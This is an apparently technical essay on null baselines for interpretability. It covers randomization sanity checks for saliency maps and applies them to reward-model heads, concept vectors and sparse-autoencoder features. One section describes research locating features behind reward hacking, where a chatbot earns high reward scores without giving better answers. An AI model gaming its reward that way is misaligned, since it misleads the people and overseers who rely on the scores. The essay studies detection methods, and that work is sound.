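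A researcher can also test the null itself, as Gotelli did, on data where the answer is known. This is easier with reward models than with species on islands, because a researcher can build a reward head with known properties. To check whether the test misses real effects, they can build a head that points along ten chosen features and add random noise until the test no longer finds them. To check for false positives, they can run the test on heads unrelated to any preference and count how often it still finds something. Those heads should be generated differently from the null's own random heads. The null that shuffled everything would have looked sound if Gotelli had tried it only on completely shuffled tables.

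## Randomizing the model: what the saliency-map tests showed

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a neural network's classification of an image. Researchers have many methods for computing one by tracing the network's output back to the pixels, and they often chose among these methods by how sensible the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output, even though an edge detector doesn't use a neural network.

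"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network learned. This tests the attribution method itself, whereas the nulls for finches and brain maps tested individual findings. If a method fails, all its findings are suspect, so it makes sense to run this test first.

### Three ways to randomize

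In *cascading randomization*, the researcher replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recomputes the map, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. In *independent randomization*, the researcher randomizes a single layer and leaves the others unchanged, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

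The last test randomizes the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same images for both.

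The saliency-map tests used four measures of similarity between two maps. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank pixels by importance. One kept the signs, so that a pixel could count against a class, and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, using means, variances and covariances. The fourth correlates edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real maps with random noise, and every average similarity was within 0.005 of zero.

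| Method | How it computes the map | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes if a pixel changes slightly | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average gradients | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays |
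| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, still highlights the digit |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were randomized. In one example, a trained network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, and a doctor could have found either one convincing.

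Whether gradient × input and integrated gradients pass the test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

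### Maps that copy the image

Guided backpropagation fails because it reconstructs the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with random weights. Each filter takes a small patch of the image as input and activates only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that activated, and because it discards negative gradients, it never subtracts one. The filters point in random directions, but those that activated all point at least slightly toward the patch. Their components along the patch add up and the rest cancel, so the sum is approximately the patch, and the map of the whole image is approximately a copy of the input.

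The copy gets more accurate as the number of filters grows. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. The ordinary gradient both adds and subtracts filters, so in a random network they cancel out and the map is noise.

Other methods lose the information from the top of the network on the way down. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that replace the gradient with a custom relevance score. Several of them pass only positive relevance backward, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector toward the same direction. For example, let each layer use the matrix

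$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After four layers, the vector (1, 0) becomes (41, 40) and (0, 1) becomes (40, 41), so two vectors that started at right angles are now nearly parallel. If they stood for the classes "cat" and "dog", their explanations would look the same. Sixt and colleagues found this in a real network, where one method produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, reliably avoided the problem.

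Edges in a saliency map can also come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides one small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on where the filter responds nearby. In a uniform region the filter responds the same way everywhere, so all the pixels there get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of responses changes and so does the gradient, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

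Gradient × input has a simpler problem. A black pixel has the value zero, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. As they randomized an image network, the version without the multiplication had an SSIM about half as high as the version with it.

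Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a reward model. Both versions of the method gave maps unrelated to the originals as soon as the researchers randomized the classifier on top. The coordinates of a word's vector have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and summing their importance lets positive and negative values cancel. A method can therefore pass the test on text even if it fails on images.

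### Disputes over the verdict

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of task had confounded the results. Each MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit on an empty background. A correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too, because even random filters respond differently to pen strokes and empty background. The maps then match even though the method is working properly.

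To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of the image determined the answer. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the ordinary gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

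They judged example maps by eye, which the paper on the original tests warned against. Their result also doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because the digit and shape networks learned their tasks separately and so probably differed in their early layers as well as their output layers. A map that depends only on the early layers would then differ between the networks too. The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it responds to the output layer.

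Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection, to the randomization itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they compared the randomization test with one that blurs the regions a map marks as most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomization test but substantially better than the gradient methods on the blurring test.

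A correct saliency map can stay similar after randomization, partly because randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a correct map gives it a low value before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay important, because a large number multiplied by a random weight is usually still larger than a small number multiplied by another. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in a network with such connections, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, so a correct explanation should stay similar too.

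The other reason is that noise gets the best possible result. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that produced pure noise would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks do look a lot like noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods did so well. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect on the map, and not to rank the methods that pass.

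### Attempts at repair

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct both faults. They first reversed the cascade, starting at the layer nearest the image. Randomizing one layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance, about 0.1%, whichever end they started from. But every method's maps changed more when they started nearest the image. Even guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now clearly depended on them. This fits the theory that such methods lose information from the later layers but keep information from the early ones.

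To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, they averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Their other repair does without similarity measures. It computes the entropy $\xi$ of a map's values, which is high if the values are spread evenly over many levels, and scores the method by the relative increase after full randomization:

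$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. However, when Hedström and colleagues included a fake method that assigned random importance to every pixel, the measure ranked it above genuine methods in some settings. They also rated the tests for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over their 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test scored 0.61, and the revised versions scored slightly higher, at 0.62 with averaged maps and 0.65 with entropy.

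Randomizing the model changed every tested method's saliency maps at least somewhat, so all the methods pass if any change counts as a pass. The test is therefore unreliable for ranking methods, and as a pass-or-fail check it may exclude almost nothing.

### The tests in current use

Researchers still run the tests routinely, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the shuffled-label test among its metrics. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the weight test top down, bottom up and one layer at a time, using a software library that offers all three. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, both describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

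Some papers still draw stronger conclusions than the test supports. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.051 after randomization for a new method, and infers that the method's maps depend on how the model works and don't simply outline the object. But the similarity score alone can't rule out that the maps are noise, because noise would also score close to zero. Noise is a less likely explanation because the maps are unusually stable when the input changes slightly.

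Whether a map passes the test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one kind of map appeared to fail by one measure and pass by another. The map's cosine similarity with its randomized version was 0.963, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine was high because the maps were smooth and had no negative values. Even two unrelated maps have a cosine of about 0.96 if their values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing a network's last three feed-forward layers left the rank correlation for one method at about 1.00, while the SSIM fell to around 0.5.

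These similarity scores are easier to interpret with a reference level. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather, compares the trained model's maps with those of random models, and the random models' maps with each other. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's maps were less similar to those of the random models than the random models' maps were to each other. The similarity between random models shows how much of a map comes from the input and the architecture, so researchers don't have to guess what counts as low similarity.

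### The reward head as the top layer

The reward attributions correspond closely to two of the saliency methods. If the dictionary sits directly before a linear reward head, and we ignore the final normalization, a feature's reward alignment is the gradient of the score with respect to its activation, and its reward contribution is gradient × input. Replacing the head changes the alignments completely, but the contributions keep the pattern of the activations.

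Ranking features by absolute contribution can make an attribution look independent of the head when it isn't. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active on a response, the sizes that Shi and colleagues used, the other 16,320 features contribute exactly zero under any head. The same 64 features therefore always rank highest, and the rank correlation between any two heads exceeds 0.9999. If we keep the signs, the correlation between two unrelated heads averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, which shows that the attribution does depend on the head.

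Restricting the comparison to active features doesn't fully solve this, because strong activations tend to produce large contributions under any head. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of equal length, and one is ten times as active as the other. Under a random head, the less active feature has the larger absolute contribution only about 6% of the time. The right reference level is again the similarity between random heads.

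The objection about tasks also applies to reward models, which researchers often test on pairs of responses that differ in a single respect, such as bold type. Only the features related to bold type then have different activations in the two responses, so attribution assigns them the whole score gap for any head that gives them some weight. Because this attribution is correct for each of these heads, it can't distinguish the trained head from the others. Pairs that differ in several ways avoid this problem, much as Yona and Greenfeld's images with two objects do.

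Replacing only the reward head is the first step of the cascade. The scores become useless for predicting preferences, but the transformer below the head is unchanged. A researcher would then randomize the transformer's layers from the top down. As long as those layers lie above the SAE, the features and their activations stay the same. Intervention effects may change because they pass through the randomized layers. They probably won't change completely, since the hidden state also bypasses each layer through a skip connection. Once the cascade reaches the layers below the SAE, the dictionary no longer fits the hidden states, and the researcher has to repeat the whole analysis, as with an untrained transformer.

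Some attributions fail at the first step. The ranking that Shi and colleagues used doesn't involve $w$, so it would be the same for every head.

An attribution can pass the randomization test and still be wrong. Suppose a programming error assigns each feature the alignment of the next feature in the dictionary. Nearly every attribution is incorrect, but all of them change when $w$ changes, so the analysis passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for results that also appear in randomized networks "a low bar". To find this error, the researcher could remove a feature and check whether the score changes by the predicted amount.

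The feature descriptions don't change when only the head changes, because they depend on the features' activations and not on $w$. The random head's top ten may therefore be just as easy to read, with entries such as "cites a source" and "apologizes to the user", although that head has learned nothing about preferences. Readable descriptions can persist for the same reason the bird stayed visible in the saliency map.

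## Replacing the reward head

If a reward head uses a feature, a head with different weights should use it less. To test this, a researcher replaces the weight vector $w$ with another vector and recomputes the test statistic. If the hidden states are stored, the transformer doesn't have to run again, so testing even a thousand replacement heads takes little compute.

There are four useful replacements. Each shares something with the real head that the one above it lacks.

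| Replacement head | How to make it | What beating it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random unit vector | Draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and divide by the length | Any direction would do as well | The hidden states vary mostly along a few directions |
| Covariance-matched vector | Add up the differences between paired responses with random signs | Any direction in which responses often differ would do as well | The way the head was fitted |
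| Scrambled-label head | Flip a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as chosen, then refit | Fitting a head to meaningless labels gives the same result | A surface property that predicts the labels |
| Head for another target | Mark the longer response as chosen, for example, then refit | The feature matters just as much for length | Properties nobody trained a head for |

A useful first check is whether $w$ is the reward head. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) reused the public code for LoRe, a method that fits reward models to individual users. That code loaded one column of an internal matrix instead of the head. Taking the dot product of $w$ and the normalized final hidden state catches this error, because the real head reproduces the model's score.

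### A random unit vector

Take a feature direction $d$ of length 1 and a random unit vector $u$ in $n$ dimensions. Every direction is equally likely for $u$, so we can rotate the coordinates until $d$ is the first axis. The cosine between the two is then just the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot d)^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

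The cosine between a random head and any feature chosen in advance is very close to normally distributed, so it lies between −0.031 and 0.031 for 95% of random heads.

When a researcher ranks a whole dictionary, the largest cosine needs a higher limit. Among $N$ independent directions, the largest cosine is close to the value that a single direction exceeds with probability $1/N$. For 65,536 features, this is 4.3 standard deviations, or a cosine of about 0.07. The limit rises slowly with the number of features, from about 0.06 for 16,384 to about 0.08 for the 1.3 million that Sun and colleagues searched. Dictionaries contain many similar features, which lowers the limit a little.

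### Directions that hidden states favor

These limits are too easy to exceed, because real hidden states are far from evenly spread over 4,096 dimensions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) recorded the final hidden states of two reward models for 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice. For each kind of advice, the average hidden state was more than 97% as long as a typical individual one, which is possible only if the individual ones are nearly parallel. In the model based on Llama, the average for sound advice was at an angle of 77.9° to the reward head, a cosine of 0.21. That is 13 standard deviations above the mean for a random unit vector, so a feature that did little more than copy this average would look like a major discovery.

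*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAE features can share a component along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and that this alone makes them look similar. A shared direction can also make a feature and a head look similar. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with a dominant direction, that direction contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their cosine, which is already above the limit for a dictionary of 65,536 features.

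A head trained on nonsense would also favor these directions. For one preference pair, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(h_c - h_r),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of $h_c - h_r$ to the head. Whatever the labels mean, the head builds up along the directions in which paired responses differ most.

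A covariance-matched head imitates this. The researcher takes $h_c - h_r$ for every pair, gives each difference a random sign, and adds them up. If the head starts at zero, the result is proportional to the first full training step on scrambled labels. Its cosine with a feature direction $d$ has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{d^\top \Sigma\, d}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences with random signs and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is their total variance. If the variance is the same in every direction, this is $1/4096$ again. If 100 directions share half of the variance equally, it rises to $0.5/100 = 0.005$ for a feature that lies within them.

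| How the variance is spread | Standard deviation of the cosine | A cosine of 0.080 is | A cosine of 0.245 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 4,096 directions | 0.016 | 5.1 standard deviations | 15.7 |
| Half of it in 100 directions | 0.071 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Half of it in 10 directions | 0.22 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

A low cosine can also occur between two heads whose scores are strongly correlated. Eldagla and colleagues fitted new reward directions on the hidden states of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model. They used preference data from PRISM and Community Alignment, which both record who made each choice. The direction fitted to Community Alignment had a cosine of only 0.055 with Skywork's own head, yet the two heads' scores had a correlation of 0.75. This is possible because the correlation weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it.

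Eldagla and colleagues also removed the component of the fitted direction along Skywork's head. They write that this did not change the accuracy, but their table shows a drop on Community Alignment from 70.5% to 66.3%, even though the vector kept 99.85% of its length. Comparing contributions to the score gap instead of cosines accounts for differences in variance.

### A head fitted to scrambled preferences

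A covariance-matched head takes one step of training, while a scrambled-label head goes through the full training. The scrambled-label head should be compared with a head refitted in the same way on the true labels, because a refitted head may differ greatly from the original. The directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to real preferences had cosines of 0.01 and 0.05 with the model's original head.

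The penalty on large weights has a strong effect on the result. In a least-squares version of the fit, the component of a scrambled-label head along a direction in which the differences have variance $s$ has a typical size proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{s + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Compare a direction with variance 100 to one with variance 1. If the penalty is very strong, the head's component along the high-variance direction is about ten times larger, as in a covariance-matched head. If the penalty is close to zero, it is about ten times *smaller*, because a small weight is enough to produce a large change in score. A scrambled-label head with a weak penalty can therefore be easier to beat on cosines than a covariance-matched one, so the real and scrambled fits need the same penalty and number of steps.

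Eldagla and colleagues ran this control for their fitted directions. The directions fitted to scrambled labels predicted held-out preferences at chance (50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment) and were nearly orthogonal to the directions fitted to real labels, with cosines of 0.004 and −0.011. They also compared the directions with vectors for eleven named concepts, such as confidence and formatting. Seven of the eleven beat 10,000 random directions with the real labels, and none did after scrambling. This is good evidence that the seven came from the preferences rather than the fitting procedure.

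Accuracy on the training pairs would not have shown this. A linear head with 4,096 weights can fit any labels on 4,096 pairs if the pairs' difference vectors are linearly independent. The attribution should therefore be computed on held-out pairs for both real and scrambled heads.

The true labels may be predictable for a trivial reason, and the comparison can miss this because scrambling removes that reason along with everything else that predicts them. In the LoRe code, a formatting bug wrapped every rejected response in the brackets and quotation marks of a Python list, so a feature for square brackets would have beaten every scrambled-label head. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug.

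The stored hidden states also come from a network already trained on the real preferences. When Puri and Prakash trained a reward model to prefer harmful advice, the head's direction changed by less than half a degree, but the model went from never preferring the harmful response to preferring it in 88% to 98% of pairs, so nearly all the learning happened below the head. Refitting only the head therefore tests how the model converts its hidden states into a reward, but not how preference training changed those states.

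### A head trained for another purpose

Unlike a real head, a head trained on scrambled labels has no skill on new pairs, because scrambled labels contain no pattern to learn. Some features may be useful for almost any skill, and to check for them, the researcher needs a head that has learned something other than preference.

The idea resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's hidden states. High accuracy may mean that the hidden states represent parts of speech, or only that the probe has memorized which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by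 memorizing words.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is almost as accurate on the meaningless task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity. Measuring it also changed their comparison of layers, because the language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second, but lower selectivity.

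A similar control for a reward head could assign a random number to every possible opening word and, in each pair, mark the response whose opening word has the higher number as chosen. The rule is arbitrary, but a head can learn it and apply it to new pairs. The researcher can build a null distribution by repeatedly drawing new numbers and training a new head on each draw.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized control tasks because random tags can make a trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Similarly, if the hidden state at the last token no longer encodes the opening word, the control head learns nothing and is easy to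 beat. Reporting each control head's held-out accuracy would show whether this happened.

Length is a less arbitrary and often more useful target. The researcher marks the longer response in each pair as chosen and trains a head with the usual loss. If a feature labeled "thorough explanation" contributes as large a share of the score gap under the length head as under the preference head, "long response" may be the better label. The reward model may still depend on the feature, but not necessarily because the feature represents thoroughness.

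The right target depends on the data. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that choosing the response with more words matched the raters only 50.8% of the time, so length would be a weak control there. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) compared high- and low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. Their median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, but length alone separated the two groups only modestly, with an AUC of 0.60. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other.) Adding whether the solution finished its reasoning section and boxed its final answer raised the AUC to 0.70. For data like these, a head trained to recognize complete solutions would be a stricter comparison than a length head.

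### Six concepts that all align with the reward

An analysis Nadaf published in April 2026 shows why the choice of replacement head matters. For each of six concepts, Nadaf averaged the difference in hidden states between paired texts that did and did not express it, then scaled the result to length 1. The table gives the cosine of each concept vector with the reward head. Nadaf also added between −2 and 2 times each vector to the hidden state and measured the slope, which is the change in score per unit added. The ratios are calculated here from the published values.

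| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
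| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

Every cosine in the table is significant against random unit vectors. Skywork's are 16 to 22 standard deviations from zero, and ArmoRM's smallest is 3. But Skywork's head aligns with both confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. This is geometrically possible even if the cosine between the two vectors is as low as −0.87, and it means that both vectors have a component along the head that can't be what distinguishes confidence from hedging. Perhaps the texts written to express each concept were also better responses in general, or the vectors share one of the dominant directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that concept directions extracted from activations do inherit such directions.

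Nadaf's behavioral tests also match the concept names poorly. Skywork scored confident versions of a response lower than hedged ones, and longer versions lower than shorter ones, although its head aligns positively with the confidence and verbosity vectors. These tests used only two and three pairs, so they are weak evidence.

Eldagla and colleagues measured eleven concepts against the same Skywork head, using their own example texts. All eleven cosines were larger in size than 0.031, the value that 95% of random directions are expected to fall below, but the concepts overlapped too much to count as eleven separate findings. The vectors for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and by an entropy-based measure the eleven vectors spanned only about 3.5 independent directions. The vectors also depended on the example texts. When two language models wrote texts for six of the concepts from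 identical prompts, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67, and for repetition the cosine was −0.25. Skywork would seem to penalize repetition with one set of texts but might seem to reward it with the other. Replacing the head can't reveal this problem, because the concept vector stays the same.

The slopes look like separate, causal evidence for Skywork's alignments, but they may only repeat them. The ratio of slope to cosine is between 2.82 and 2.95 for all six concepts. According to Nadaf's appendix, the vector goes into the hidden state of the last token at a layer the user can choose, and the default is the final one. No attention or feed-forward layer remains after that point, only normalization and the head. If the gains in the normalization are roughly equal, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score by about

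$$\Delta r \approx \alpha\,\frac{w \cdot v}{\rho} = \alpha\,\frac{\|w\|}{\rho}\cos(w, v),$$

where $\rho$ is the root mean square of the hidden state's coordinates. The factor $\|w\|/\rho$ is the same for every concept, so the slope is the cosine multiplied by a constant.

This is an interpretation of the published table. Nadaf reads the result differently, taking Skywork's straight dose-response lines as a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But at the final layer, a small step along any vector, even a random one, gives a nearly straight line. A real test would be to add the vectors at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could amplify or cancel them.

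ArmoRM's ratios vary by a factor of two. Its cosines use the average of its 19 directions, which only approximates the head that produces each score, so the slopes are probably the better guide. Agreement and helpfulness have similar cosines, but helpfulness has more than twice the slope.

### Dictionaries trained with the reward head

So far the dictionary has had nothing to do with the head, which makes it fair to replace one and keep the other. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use a dictionary for which this isn't true. Their method starts from a chatbot's behavior before and after RLHF. It trains a reward network to tell the two apart, then trains an SAE on the vector $h$ just before that network's linear head. The SAE's loss has two terms:

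$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat h)^2.$$

The second term penalizes errors that would change the score. With $e = h - \hat h$, the loss is $\|e\|^2 + \lambda (w \cdot e)^2$, so an error along $w$ is penalized $1 + \lambda\|w\|^2$ times as much as an equally large error perpendicular to it. If $\|w\| = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the factor is 11. Training an ordinary SAE on hidden states stretched along $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ would have the same effect. The SAE will tend to use more of its features for that direction, whether or not it has anything to do with preference.

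Replacing $w$ with a random head $u$ while keeping this dictionary would favor the real head, because the features were fitted to it. A fair null requires putting $u$ into the loss, training a new dictionary, and computing the alignments $u \cdot d_i$ with that dictionary. The hidden states should vary as much along $u$ as along $w$, or the loss's second term will have a different weight. A head trained on scrambled labels and scaled to give the same spread of scores as $w$ would meet this condition.

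Replacing the reward head takes more compute than the other nulls because the SAE must be retrained each time, but it is still feasible. The hidden states stay the same, and Eldagla and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features in about 15 minutes on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues trained their head on the activations of a finished SAE, so a researcher using their model only needs to retrain the head.

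Beigi and colleagues look for features behind reward hacking, in which a chatbot gains high scores without giving better answers. For each feature, they average the reward contribution over a set of hacked responses, subtract the average over the SAE's training data, and divide by the standard deviation over the same data to get $H_i$. They select features with $H_i$ above 2 and a positive average contribution on the hacked responses. Their permutation test repeats the calculation on random samples of the training data, but doesn't randomize the head or the dictionary.

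The reward alignment almost disappears from this calculation. Every contribution of a feature contains its alignment as a factor, so the alignment appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Apart from a small constant added for numerical stability,

$$H_i = \operatorname{sign}(w \cdot d_i)\;\frac{\text{mean of } f_i \text{ on hacked responses} - \text{mean of } f_i \text{ in training data}}{\text{standard deviation of } f_i \text{ in training data}}.$$

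A feature with an alignment of 0.001 can thus qualify as easily as one with an alignment of 1. With the same dictionary, a random head would give each feature a positive alignment half the time, so on average it would select half of the features that are unusually active on hacked responses. Beigi and colleagues selected 22 features for excessive length and 19 for excessive refusals. Judging whether the head contributed to these results would require knowing how many unusually active features had a negative alignment.

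The permutation test is also very easy to pass. The average of 100 randomly drawn responses has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale of $H_i$, so the threshold of 2 is 20 standard deviations from the mean.

A reward can also shape a dictionary through the choice of training data. Nagilla and colleagues trained an SAE on high- and low-reward solutions, with no reward term in the loss, and then picked the features that best separated the two groups. The groups formed clear clusters on those features. When they applied the same procedure to an SAE trained on ordinary text, no feature met their criterion. They concluded that their SAE had fitted that set of solutions, but add that a decisive comparison would need an SAE trained in the same way on solutions not selected by reward.

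### Whether a few features carry the reward

Nadaf left for later work the question of whether the alignments $w \cdot d_i$ across a dictionary are heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest. If they are, a small set of features might account for most of the reward. Nobody appears to have published this distribution. Beigi and colleagues report only the features they selected. Eldagla and colleagues trained a 16,384-feature SAE on Skywork's hidden states, but report only how closely the top 50 features match across different heads.

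Heavy tails would need a null baseline too, because a head that has learned nothing can produce them. Suppose that 1% of 65,536 features lie within the 100 directions that hold half of the variance. About 200 of those features would then have an absolute cosine above 0.07 with a covariance-matched head, compared with about one feature in the whole dictionary for a random unit vector.

The overlaps that Eldagla and colleagues do report suggest that the largest alignments are a poor guide to which features determine the score. Skywork's own head and the direction fitted to PRISM shared only one of their 50 most aligned features. Two random sets of 50 would share at least one about 14% of the time. Yet the two heads' scores had a correlation of 0.63, so they scored responses fairly similarly even though their lists of top features were almost entirely different.

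## Comparing the features with a random dictionary

Replacing the reward head leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it can't show whether the dictionary's features are good units for an explanation. Many different sets of features give the same scores. In the toy model, citing a source ($f_c$) adds 2 points per unit and rambling ($f_r$) subtracts 1. We could define two other features, $g_1 = f_c + f_r$ and $g_2 = f_c - f_r$, and write the score as

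$$2f_c - f_r = 0.5\,g_1 + 1.5\,g_2.$$

Every response has the same score as before, but the attribution is different. A rambling response now gains half a point for $g_1$ and loses 1.5 points for $g_2$. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

Researchers prefer the SAE's description because they expect training to find features that the network really has. They can test this by repeating the analysis with a dictionary whose directions or activation patterns are randomly generated.

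### What the two dictionaries should have in common

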